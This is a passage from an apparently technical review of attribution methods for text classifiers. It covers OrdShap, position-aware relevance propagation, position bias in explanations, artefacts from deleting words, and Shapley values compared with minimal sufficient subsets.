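The second estimates only the averages and slopes. It runs the classifier on texts with random words masked and the rest shuffled, then fits

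$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i + \sum_{i \in S} (\text{place of } i - \text{mean place})\,\beta_i$$

to the changes in output. The $\alpha_i$ are the value scores and the $\beta_i$ the position scores. This is much like LIME's surrogate, except that it has a second weight for each word and the samples include reordered texts. It is faster because every run of the classifier helps to estimate the scores of all the words at once.

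Both versions of OrdShap are slower than ordinary methods. On film reviews, with sentences as the units, KernelSHAP (the regression version of SHAP) took about 2 seconds per explanation on one graphics processor. The regression version of OrdShap took 55 seconds, and the sampling version took over 11 minutes. On one set of hospital records, sampling took 41 minutes. Only the regression version is therefore practical for most uses, but it leaves out the matrix that would show patterns such as a word mattering only in first or last place.

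### Tests on artificial and real data

The developers first used artificial sequences of ten tokens. Token A adds $0.1i^2 + 2$ to the output at position $i$, B adds $0.1i^2$, C adds 2 at any position, and D adds nothing. Three more tokens subtract what A, B and C add. The second model passes the total through a curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1.

These tokens are easy to confuse when a score mixes value with position. In the plain additive version, A in first place contributes 2.1, B in fifth place contributes 2.5 and C always contributes 2. OrdShap's two scores separated all seven tokens in both models, and the standard methods could not do so in either. For the additive version, the exact value scores are 5.85 for A, 3.85 for B and 2 for C, with slopes of 1.1, 1.1 and 0. B's value score is higher than C's because "value" here means the average effect over all places, so a strong effect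 in late places raises it. The slope of 1.1 is also an average, since moving B from first to second place adds 0.3 and moving it from ninth to tenth adds 1.9.

The real data came from two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU, and from IMDB film reviews. In the hospital records, each token stood for a laboratory test, a drug or an infusion, and BERT classifiers predicted whether the patient would die or would stay for at least three days. For the reviews, the developers used an existing DistilBERT sentiment classifier and scored whole sentences. The only natural-language test therefore examined the order of sentences, not the position of individual words.

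To check the position scores, they moved items with positive scores towards the end and items with negative scores towards the start, and recorded the probability of the label that the classifier had originally predicted. Good position scores should keep that probability high. These are the average results as more and more items move:

| Task | OrdShap position scores | Best other method | Random scores |
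|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

Random scores are the fairest comparison. The other methods were not designed to show which way to move an item, so their weak results are little evidence against them. OrdShap's gain over random moves is large for eICU but only 0.013 for film reviews, where each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.01.

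A second test examined the value scores. The developers kept only the highest-scoring items, or masked them, and shuffled the text before running the classifier. OrdShap usually did best, but on film reviews it was practically tied with KernelSHAP. Keeping only the top sentences gave an average score for preserving the original label of 0.866 with OrdShap and 0.863 with KernelSHAP. Masking the top sentences did slightly more damage when KernelSHAP ranked them. OrdShap would therefore add little for a film-review classifier, despite taking thirty times as long.

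### How much real classifiers depend on position

The hospital results are the clearest evidence here that a trained classifier can depend heavily on the position of its input tokens. For one patient, the classifier predicted a stay of less than three days, but reordering the same tests and drugs often changed that prediction. KernelSHAP gave a large score to a bedside glucose test. OrdShap attributed the test's importance mainly to its position, because the predicted stay was longer when the test came late in the sequence. This is medically plausible, since the test is routine and reveals little about a patient by itself.

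Potassium chloride's value score pointed to a short stay, but its late position weakened the effect, so its KernelSHAP score was fairly low. A doctor reading only the KernelSHAP scores would overrate the glucose test and underrate the drug.

Unlike the words in ordinary prose, the tokens in a hospital record form a timeline, so moving one changes the patient's recorded history. A classifier should react to some of these changes. But shuffling can also create impossible histories, such as a treatment before the test that led to it, so part of the reaction may be due to unfamiliar input. For such data, the developers describe a version that assigns positions to groups, such as all the events of one hospital visit, and averages over the order within each group. The same approach would suit a text in which a word's paragraph matters more than its exact position.

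Lu and Datta's experiment with stray punctuation marks showed that position can matter in ordinary sentences even when it should not. The order of whole sentences hardly affected the film-review classifier in the OrdShap experiments. These results do not conflict, because they concern different tasks and units, and neither shows how much text classifiers in general depend on position.

### Relevance that disappears into position vectors

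Gradient-like methods lose information about position in a different way. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the classifier's output and passes it back through the network. At each layer, it divides the amount among the inputs roughly in proportion to what each contributed. The total should stay the same at every layer, a property called conservation.

A model such as BERT adds each token's embedding $E_i$ to its position vector $P_i$ and feeds the sum, $z_i$, into the first layer. Relevance that reaches $z_i$ therefore belongs partly to the word and partly to its position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that existing versions of LRP for transformers report only the word's part and drop the position's, so the scores no longer add up to the output.

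Their correction applies the usual rule for sums to the position vector as well. For each component,

$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon},$$

where $R$ stands for relevance and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a component of the embedding is 3, the matching component of the position vector is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 2, the word gets 1.5 and its place gets 0.5. The lost share can be substantial. In three sizes of an image classifier, which adds position vectors to patches of a picture, Bakish and colleagues found that positions accounted for between 9% and 22% of the total.

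Many newer language models, including the Llama family, use rotary encoding instead of adding a position vector. In every attention layer, this encoding rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the token's position. The model compares these vectors to calculate the attention between tokens. The standard rules treat the rotation as a constant, so they give it no relevance. The corrected method gives it the average of the rotated query's relevance and the rotated key's relevance. It does this in each layer and adds the results to the token's score at the end.

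### A task with nothing but position

Bakish and colleagues construct an attention layer with two tokens to show that the loss can be total. They set the weights for queries, keys and values to zero, so the words cannot affect the output. Each value is a constant $b$, and the attention score from one token to another is the distance between them. The first token is at distance 0 from itself and has an output of 0, while the second is at distance 1 from the first and has an output of $b$.

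The outputs differ only because of position, but the standard rules give both tokens a score of zero. Relevance that flows through the values ends up in the constant $b$, which the rules leave out. Relevance that flows through the attention scores is lost at the queries and keys, which are all zero. The corrected rules assign relevance to the positions.

The construction omits the softmax, which scales each token's attention weights in a transformer so that they add up to 1. With the softmax, both tokens would take a weighted average of identical values, so both outputs would be $b$ regardless of position. The example still shows how the rules discard relevance, but this layer could not perform the task in a real transformer.

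### What the correction gains

Bakish and colleagues tested their method on Llama models fine-tuned to classify IMDB reviews. They compared it with AttnLRP, the strongest existing version of relevance propagation for transformers, and with a variant that uses only the position relevance. The tests mask tokens in the order of their scores and follow the model's output. In one pair of measures, from a test called "generation", a higher activation score and a lower squared error are better:

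| Model | Method | Activation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 |
| | Position relevance only | 0.771 | 6.792 |
| | Both | 0.796 | 6.521 |
| TinyLlama | AttnLRP | 0.803 | 8.065 |
| | Position relevance only | 0.788 | 3.918 |
| | Both | 0.806 | 4.915 |

The combined method reduces the error by 14.5% for Llama 2 and by 39% for TinyLlama. The paper's text gives 51% for TinyLlama, but that figure is for the position-only variant. In the second test, "pruning", the combined method is better than AttnLRP on three of the four measures for these models and slightly worse on the fourth, TinyLlama's error (4.082 against 4.030). For Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, the error falls by about 8% on multiple-choice questions and by 3% on predicting the next token of Wikipedia articles.

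Part of the gain depends on a separate design choice, which is to keep only positive amounts when adding up relevance across layers and components. Negative amounts in later layers then cannot cancel positive amounts from earlier ones. Without this step, the activation score for Llama 2 drops from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The step also breaks conservation in the final scores, even though the rules themselves preserve it, and stops the scores from showing that a token counted against the label.

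Surprisingly, position relevance alone does almost as well as AttnLRP, and sometimes better. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries an important signal that other methods miss. But the name "position relevance" is misleading for rotary models, because the rotation's share comes from the relevance of the queries and keys, which depend on the words. A word such as "great" can therefore have high position relevance just because its query and key matter.

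The rule also gives the rotation this share no matter how much effect the rotation has. Some components of the vectors rotate so slowly that a token's place hardly changes them in a short text, yet their rotation gets the same share as any other. High position relevance is therefore weak evidence that the word would have counted differently elsewhere. The combined score may identify the important tokens more accurately, but it adds the two parts into a single number per token, so it cannot show whether a token mattered because of its place.

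### Access to the model

OrdShap needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a commercial service that returns probabilities, but it has to run the classifier many times on shuffled text. The same is true of order-sensitive Shapley values. Position-aware relevance propagation doesn't shuffle the text and takes about as long as one backward pass through the network, but it needs the model's weights and internal activations. It also needs separate rules for each type of position encoding. Bakish and colleagues provide rules for learned vectors, sine and cosine vectors, rotary encoding and ALiBi, which lowers the attention between distant tokens.

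A developer who has the model's weights could use the fast method to select a few important words or sentences, then move only those through the text. This would test the effect of position directly and would take one model run per position for each selected item. It would also guard against the tendency of some attribution methods to score certain positions higher whatever word is there.

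## Do attribution methods favour certain positions by themselves?

An attribution method may give the first word of a text a high score whatever that word is. This is hard to detect in ordinary text, because the first word of a review may really influence the classifier more than the tenth. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) therefore built a task in which neither the tokens nor their positions carry any information about the label.

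### Random texts with random labels

Each text in the task has 20 tokens in random order and a random label. The first of three versions uses "the", "table" and the full stop, the second uses only full stops and commas, and the third uses different punctuation marks, each appearing once per text. Each version has 8,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor that replaces BERT's learned position vectors with rotary encoding. They trained each model on each version with ten different random seeds. All the classifiers performed at about chance level because there was nothing to learn.

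They then used six methods from the ferret library to explain the classifiers' outputs on the test texts, and counted how often the highest-scoring token fell at each position. If neither the method nor the classifier favoured any position, each of the 20 positions would have the highest-scoring token 5% of the time.

### Three distances

They used three measures of bias:

- **Agreement between seeds** is the average distance between the counts from any two of the ten training runs. A small distance means that retraining the model hardly changes which positions score highest.
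- **Distance from an even spread** pools the counts from all ten runs and compares them with 5% for every position.
- **Distance from the other methods** compares one method's pooled counts with those of each of the other five, and averages the results.

All three use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance between the observed shares $P$ and the even spread $U$ is

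$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i U_i\log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+U_i}{2}.$$

Suppose the first position has the top token in half of the texts and the other 19 positions split the rest equally, at 2.6% each. Then $M$ is 27.5% for the first position and 3.8% for each of the others. The first sum is 0.163 and the second is 0.247. Their average is 0.205, and its square root is 0.45.

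If the top token were always in first position, the distance would be 0.92, the maximum. Random picks would give about 0.02, because 10,000 picks would be unlikely to spread out perfectly evenly. The maximum depends on the number of categories and is only 0.68 for three and 0.56 for two, so scores for texts with 20 positions are not comparable with scores for two kinds of token.

### The plain gradient stands out

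These are the distances from an even spread over the 20 positions:

| Method | "The", "table", full stop: BERT | ModernBERT | Full stop, comma: BERT | ModernBERT | Punctuation marks: BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
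| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The plain gradient has the largest position bias in five of the six columns. If the bias favours a single position, a distance of 0.53 means that this position has the top token in about 60% of the texts, and 0.66 means about 76%. For integrated gradients, 0.11 and 0.16 correspond to about 12% and 16%. On the full stops and commas, the plain gradient for ModernBERT strongly favoured the very first token. (Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two common tests of faithfulness, did not flag this bias.)

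The name "integrated gradients" is misleading in this comparison. In ferret's code, the method labelled "Integrated Gradient" leaves out the factor $x_i - x'_i$ from the standard formula, while the version labelled "× input" includes it. The standard method's scores on the full stops and commas are therefore the "× input" ones, 0.31 and 0.34. These are well below the plain gradient's scores, but two to three times those of the version without the factor.

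The plain gradient is also the only one of the six methods that drops the sign of its scores, because Captum, the library that computes it for ferret, returns absolute values by default. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) applies all six methods to "Great movie for a great nap!", and only the plain gradient gives every token a positive score.

This alone could produce much of the gap. In some network, the first token might always have the strongest effect, but a positive one in half of the texts and a negative one in the other half. Two methods could both describe this network correctly and still get different distances. One that ignores the sign would pick the first token every time, for a distance of 0.92, while one that looks for the highest signed score would pick it only half of the time, for a distance of about 0.45.

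By the same reasoning, the plain gradient's 76% for ModernBERT becomes 38%, which gives a distance of 0.36, exactly the figure for gradient × input. For BERT, the calculation gives 0.29, but the actual figure is 0.37. The exact match for ModernBERT is probably luck, and the calculation assumes that Kamp and colleagues ranked tokens by signed score. Still, keeping the signs might by itself reduce position bias somewhat.

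### Positions and tokens

ModernBERT had lower position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but the two models were about equal on the full stops and commas. BERT had less bias towards particular tokens in 15 of 18 comparisons. On the punctuation marks, the average distance from an even spread over tokens was 0.19 for BERT and 0.29 for ModernBERT, and the plain gradient reached 0.56 on ModernBERT.

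Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two kinds of bias. They had expected rotary encoding to reduce both. With only two models, which also differ in size and training data, we cannot tell which difference is responsible.

Part of the trade-off between token bias and position bias comes from how they are measured, since only one token per text can have the top score. A method that always picked the question mark would spread its choices evenly over the positions, because the question mark is equally likely to be anywhere. A method that always picked the first position would spread its choices evenly over the punctuation marks. A method with a strong bias of one kind can therefore have only a weak bias of the other. The plain gradient on ModernBERT fits this pattern well, with a token bias of 0.56 and a position bias of 0.05 on the same texts.

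### Three causal sentences in six orders

The second experiment used real sentences from texts on topics such as climate change and traffic congestion. The two models had to recognise statements of cause and effect, which contained markers such as "because" or "depend on". Each text joined three causal sentences or three non-causal ones, and the data contained all six orders of every trio. The models were trained on 5,400 texts and tested on 600, and both solved the task almost perfectly.

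One of the three sentences probably has the clearest signal, but across the six orders it appears twice in each position. If position makes no difference, the top-scoring token should therefore be in the first, second and last sentence equally often. The design also balances sentence length, which would otherwise matter because a long sentence has more tokens that could score highest.

BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially for the non-causal texts. Its position bias in the random texts was also mostly towards the end. ModernBERT's explanations were nearly even for the non-causal texts, with distances of 0.01 to 0.03. For the causal texts, its distances ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP. If only one of the three sentences were favoured, a distance of 0.11 would mean that it had the top token about 46% of the time instead of 33%.

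But an explanation that favours the last sentence may be accurate. Each of the three sentences reveals the label, so a classifier that read only the last one could be right every time. Training on all six orders ensures that no position predicts the label better than another, but it doesn't force BERT to use all positions equally. If BERT relies more on the last sentence, a faithful explanation should highlight that sentence more often.

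### The method or the network?

Kamp and colleagues conclude that the bias probably comes from the attribution methods, not the models, because nothing in the data would have led the models to favour any position. Their own definitions don't support a conclusion this strong. They note that the distance from an even spread combines the model's bias with the method's, and the title of their paper calls explanation bias a "product" of several causes.

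A network that has learned nothing useful can still react more strongly to some positions than to others. BERT and ModernBERT arrive with everything they learned in pretraining, and random labels don't erase it. Training on random labels can also leave traces of its own:

- Networks can memorise such labels. In an earlier test of explanation methods for images, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) trained networks on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training examples right. A text classifier that memorised some of its examples might well recognise them by the tokens in a few positions.
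- Networks also adapt to the inputs themselves. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that the weights of image classifiers aligned with the main directions of variation in the pictures even though the labels were random.

A network can favour certain tokens or positions before it has seen any data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that when GPT-style networks with random weights were given random sequences, a tiny set of tokens dominated their predictions. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) derive a preference for certain positions, often the beginning and end of a text over the middle, from the architecture of causal transformers. Their theory does not cover BERT, where each token can also draw on later ones.

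The ten training runs provide some evidence about BERT and ModernBERT. The attribution method was the same in every run, so any change in the favoured positions between runs must come partly from the networks. The average distance between two runs was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, compared with about 0.08 for random picks on 1,000 texts. Kamp and colleagues ran a similar check by simulation, and in every case the runs differed from one another significantly more than random picks would. This mainly shows that each run favours its own positions, although Kamp and colleagues interpret it as a reproducible pattern.

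Pooling the ten runs cancels out position preferences that differ between them and keeps those they share. The shared preferences could still come from the pretrained network that all the runs started from, rather than from the attribution method.

Kamp and colleagues argue that if the network were the only cause of the bias, every method would show the same bias for the same network. Different methods show different biases, so the choice of method must matter. But this doesn't show which method is right, or that any is wrong, since the methods measure different things. As in the example with the signs, two correct descriptions of one network can lead to very different counts.

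Kamp and colleagues found that the method furthest from the rest also had the largest position bias in all six combinations of model and data. This is partly automatic, because if most methods are close to an even spread, any method far from it is also far from them. But a method can differ greatly from the others and still have the least bias. On the full stops and commas, LIME had the smallest position bias for ModernBERT (0.07) but the second-largest distance from the other methods (0.31). The same was true of the unmultiplied version of integrated gradients for BERT. A user who rejected methods because they disagreed with the majority could therefore discard the least biased one.

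The same method's position bias can also vary widely between networks and data. The plain gradient's bias on ModernBERT was 0.66 for the full stops and commas but only 0.05 for the punctuation marks, for which its bias on BERT was 0.44. A method with a fixed preference for certain positions could not produce this pattern.

A simple example proves that Partition SHAP, ferret's default version of SHAP, can create a position bias even when the classifier ignores position. According to the SHAP documentation, the method arranges tokens in a hierarchy of groups and divides the credit among the groups first. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if at least two of three words are present, wherever they are. The ordinary Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the software puts the first two words in one group and the third in another, the first group alone raises the output to 1, and the third word alone adds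 nothing. The first two words then get 1/2 each and the third gets 0.

By contrast, if the first token has the largest gradient, the output does react most strongly to a small change there, but it is a mistake to read this sensitivity as the token's contribution to the prediction. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) show in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that sensitivity and contribution can differ widely. They trained an LSTM on 100-step sequences of random noise, except for one block of steps whose values revealed the class.

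With the block in the middle, the network was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used those steps. Yet the overlap between the gradient scores and the block was 0.000. The gradient has to pass back through every later step, and each one can shrink it. If 80% survives each step, only about 0.1% is left after 30 steps. With the block near the start, the overlap was also 0.000, but accuracy was only 53.4%. The network had failed to learn the task, so there was nothing to detect. The zero overlap therefore had two different causes, which could be distinguished only by measuring accuracy on a task with a known answer.

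BERT and ModernBERT have no such chain of steps, so this mechanism doesn't explain their results. One could test them directly by replacing the token in each position in turn and recording how much the output changes. If every position had the same effect, a preference for the first one could not come from how the network uses the text. Kamp and colleagues did not measure this for each position, so it is still unknown how much of the bias comes from the attribution method.

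### How readers distort scores

Readers may misjudge even an unbiased score. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed people 150 sentences from Wikipedia with each word shaded according to its score. They told participants that a model had used the words to decide whether the sentence stated a fact. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores were random for 64 participants and real SHAP values for 36.

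A word's own shading had by far the clearest effect on its rating, as it should, but the shading of its neighbours also affected it. When the scores were random and two words formed a phrase such as "New York", a strongly shaded "New" could make "York" seem more important than its own shading indicated. When the neighbouring words were unrelated, a word next to a strongly shaded one seemed less important. The effects of left and right neighbours differed.

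With real SHAP values, the pattern changed. The significant effect came from right neighbours in the same phrase, and its direction depended on how strong the word's own score was, so a simple rule can't correct the distortion. The experiment still shows that readers don't treat word scores as separate numbers, even though the methods present them that way. If a method gives a high score to the wrong word, the reader may also misjudge the word next to it.

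Word length and other irrelevant features also influenced the ratings. A word's position in the sentence had no significant effect in either group, so readers do not seem to add a position bias of their own. However, the analysis left out the first and last words of each sentence because they have only one neighbour.

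## What do word scores show when only part of the text decides the prediction?

A film-review classifier may give the same answer whatever the second half of a review contains. This could happen because the software cuts texts at a maximum length, so the classifier never receives the second half. The first half might also include "3 out of 10", and the classifier has learned to rely on ratings. Or both halves might be scathing, and either would be enough for the label "negative".

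A good explanation would look different in each of these cases. It should give words past the cut-off a score of zero. If a rating settles the label, it should give the rating a high score and show that the rating overrides everything else. If either half is enough, it should show that too. Word scores computed by deletion can be wrong even for words past the cut-off, and one number per word cannot show that a rating overrides the rest or that either half is enough.

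### Words past the cut-off

DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) puts the average IMDB film review at about 300 tokens, but the longest reviews exceed the limit and lose their endings unless the developer splits them up.

Take a classifier with a much tighter limit. It reads only the first two words of a text and returns 1 if one of them is "great". Given "the plot was great", it reads "the plot" and returns 0. The word "great" played no part in this, but some methods give it a score anyway:

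| Method | "the", "plot" and "was", each | "great" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, with deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, with deletion | −1/6 | +1/2 |
| LIME, default settings | about −0.39 | about +0.10 |
| Any of these, with masking | 0 | 0 |

Deleting words can move later words into the part of the text that the classifier reads. Here the classifier reads only the first two words of "the plot was great", so it misses "great" and returns 0. Without "the" and "plot", the text is "was great", and the classifier returns 1. In the Shapley calculation, adding "great" raises the output if at most one other word is already present. This happens in half of the orders in which the words can be added, so "great" scores 1/2. The scores must add up to 0, because the full text and the empty text both get 0, so the other three words share −1/2. Masking the other words instead of deleting them leaves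 "great" in fourth place, where the classifier never reads it.

A reader of the LIME scores would conclude that three neutral words kept the review from being classified as positive, which is true in the sense that they took up the space. The leave-one-out zeros are correct only by luck. In "plot was great", deleting either of the first two words moves "great" into second place, so those words score −1 each and "great" scores 0.

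The same thing happens at realistic lengths. If the classifier reads only the first $k$ words and "great" is at position $m > k$, the Shapley value of "great" under deletion is $k/m$, and the words before it share a total of $-k/m$. In a 1,000-word review with a limit of 500, a "great" at the end scores +1/2 and each other word scores about −0.0005, so the only strongly highlighted word would be one that the classifier never received.

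Gradient methods avoid this error because a word that has been cut off has no embedding in the network. Masking usually avoids it too, but it can fail if the tokeniser splits the placeholder into several tokens. With a four-token placeholder, masking a one-token word makes the text three tokens longer and pushes the words nearest the limit past it. The simplest precaution is to cut the text to the limit first and explain only what is left.

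Masking can create similar errors in classifiers without a length limit. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a made-up rule that scores the smell of a beer from its review. The rule links each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer and returns the score for smell. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it links "peculiar" to the smell and returns −0.3. If a method masks "Tastes", the smell becomes the nearest aspect to "horrible", and the output drops to −1.

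The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", +0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". "Tastes" looks twice as important as "peculiar", the only opinion the rule used for this review. Camburu and colleagues call such effects artefacts of removing words. The values accurately reflect how the rule treats texts with words removed, but are misleading about the original text.

### When a rating overrides the review

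Some IMDB reviews contain the reviewer's own rating, which makes the rest of the review largely unnecessary for predicting the label. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) found that a classifier had learned to rely on these ratings. Its method changes as little of a text as possible to make the classifier switch labels. To turn a review positive, it tended to remove low ratings and insert high ones, and it did the reverse to turn a review negative. One edited review got a negative label although its text was still overwhelmingly positive. Bastings and colleagues conclude from such findings that BERT classifiers "largely ignore the review text" when the review includes a rating.

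Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and changed the ratings in 100 others. Removing the rating changed the predicted label for 9% of those 100 reviews, replacing it with ten minus the original rating changed 34%, and putting a 1 in positive reviews and a 10 in negative ones changed 38%. The rating is a powerful cue, but the text usually outweighs it in this classifier, because the label stayed the same in 62 of the 100 reviews even with the most contradictory rating possible.

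The gap between 9% and 38% also shows a weakness of testing importance by removal. Removing the rating makes it seem to matter little, because the remaining text usually supports the same label. The rating's influence becomes visible only when it contradicts the text.

Suppose classifier F follows a review's rating if there is one and otherwise goes by the words, while classifier G gives the rating and the word "great" equal weight. Both return 0.5 for an empty text. For "great, 9/10", both classifiers return 1, and in each case the word and the rating both have a Shapley value of 0.25 and a leave-one-out score of 0. For "great, 3/10", F returns 0, and the Shapley values are +0.25 for "great" and −0.75 for the rating. G returns 0.5, and the values are +0.5 for "great" and −0.5 for the rating. A developer who looks only at reviews where the rating and the words agree cannot tell the two classifiers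 apart.

Even on the contradictory review, "great" gets a score of +0.25 for F, although the rating makes it irrelevant. Leave-one-out is better here because it gives "great" a score of 0 and the rating −1.

Word scores help find the rating in real reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens, and found that it was in 64% of reviews with plain gradients, 78% with integrated gradients and 1.7% with random scores. They also combined word scores with a search for the training reviews that most influenced a prediction. The best combination found a number for 99% of the reviews, but other combinations did worse than integrated gradients alone.

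A reader who sees "3" highlighted still has to work out why it mattered. Bastings and colleagues point out that "3" by itself doesn't indicate a negative review, and that the tokens of "3 out of 10" mean nothing if they are scattered through the text. The word score also doesn't show whether the rating overrode the rest of the review or agreed with it.

### When either word is enough

A classifier might label a review negative if it contains "awful" or "dreadful". If the review contains both, removing either one doesn't change the label, so both have leave-one-out scores of 0. Their Shapley values are 1/2 each, as they were for classifier C, which needs at least one of two words. With ten such words in the review, each would get 1/10, although any one would have been enough for the negative label.

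Leave-one-out therefore suggests that neither word mattered. Shapley values avoid that mistake but don't show that the words are redundant, since the words get the same scores in classifier B, which needs both. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the same point with two AI models in place of words. The models always respond identically, so either could be removed without loss, yet each gets a positive Shapley value.

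Redundancy is common in the texts people usually classify. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) examined datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. The marked passages tended to be redundant when the task was to classify a single text, but tended to depend on one another when the task paired a document with a question.

The problem recurs in systems built on large language models, where the units are instructions, retrieved passages or whole agents. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds redundant material to prompts to show how methods that measure one unit at a time fail. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) duplicates every agent for a similar test, but keeps redundancy out of its main comparison because leave-one-out would then fail for reasons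 specific to that method.

### Shapley values or minimal sufficient subsets?

A different type of explanation gives a set of words instead of a score for each word. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of words that leads the classifier to (almost) the same output by itself, but no longer does if any word is removed. The angry review has two such subsets, {awful} and {dreadful}, which shows that either word is enough. If the classifier needed both words, the only such subset would be {awful, dreadful}.

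Camburu and colleagues argue that the two types answer different questions and that researchers often compare them as if there were one right answer. Their first rule returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The table adds two of their beer reviews, where the rules score the taste or add up all the aspects:

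| Text | Output | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | nice 0.40, good 0.30 | {nice} |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | good 0.42, nice 0.37, very 0.12 | {very, good} |
| "Tastes good, refreshing." | 0.6 | Tastes 0.40, good 0.10, refreshing 0.10 | {Tastes, good}, {Tastes, refreshing} |
| "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." | 1 | amazing 0.52, good 0.40, bad −0.23, smell 0.15, appearance 0.12, taste 0.03 | {amazing, appearance} |

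For the film reviews, the subsets explain the predictions better than Shapley values do. In the second review, the rule stops as soon as it finds "very good", so "nice" contributed nothing to the output of 0.9. Yet the Shapley value of "nice" is three times that of "very". The scores would mislead someone who wants to know what produced this output.

A defender of Shapley values could answer that "nice" is relevant to the classifier. Without "good", the output would still be 0.7 because of "nice", whereas "very" alone contributes nothing. Shapley values average over such altered texts, which helps predict what the classifier will do when the wording changes.

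Neither the subset nor the Shapley values explain the last beer review well. The rule adds 1 for the appearance and 0.6 for the smell, and subtracts 0.6 for the taste. The subset omits the smell and the taste because they cancel out, although the rule used them. The Shapley values include them, but make "smell" look five times as important as "taste", although the rule treats all aspects alike.

Removing words can also make sufficient subsets misleading. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", "Tastes" and the second "amazing" form a sufficient subset, because masking "smell" makes the rule link that "amazing" to the taste. The Shapley values are less misleading here, at 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. Deletion causes the same problem for the two-word reader. In "great plot was great", the last word is a sufficient subset by itself, although the classifier never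 read it in the full text.

There can also be many subsets. In the earlier example of a twelve-word text and a classifier that requires ten words, any ten are enough, so there are 66 subsets. Many methods return only one. The SIS method returns several, but no two can share a word, so it would return {Tastes, good} and miss {Tastes, refreshing}. The missing subsets matter to someone who wants a different outcome. An author who removes "awful" because it was the only word in the explanation would still have a review classified as negative if "dreadful" remained.

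Lundberg and Lee offered some evidence that people prefer Shapley values. They asked people to divide the credit when three players score 5, 4 and 0 and only the highest score counts. Everyone chose the Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0. But Camburu and colleagues note that the paper does not report how many people took part or what instructions they were given. The question was also about sharing out money, which Shapley values were designed to do fairly. People might well answer differently if asked which score determined the result.

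Camburu and colleagues suggest using subsets and scores together, which seems right for short texts. The subsets would show that "nice" was enough for the prediction, and the scores would show that "good" could have replaced most of its effect. Neither represents word order. Classifier A needs "a" before "b", yet it has the same subset for "a b" as classifier B.

### A classifier that selects its own words

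To count errors in a trained network, researchers need to know which words it ignored. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) used a network with two parts. The first part selects words from a beer review, and the second predicts a rating between 0 and 1 from those words alone. They trained separate networks for appearance, aroma and palate on about 100,000 reviews.

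An unselected word could still influence the prediction if the selector and predictor learned a private code. For example, the selector might pass on only "very" when it finds "very good", and the predictor might learn to treat a lone "very" as high praise. Camburu and colleagues therefore ran the network again on the selected words alone and kept a review only if the selector chose the same words. This check removed 72% of the aroma reviews. They also required each review to have at least one selected word whose removal from the selection changed the rating by 0.1 or more. Between 12% and 23% of the reviews passed both checks.

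A correct ranking, on their view, puts every clearly relevant word above all the unselected ones. They tested LIME, SHAP and L2X, a method that trains a second network to pick out a fixed number of important words:

| Error | Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word was unselected | LIME | 4.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
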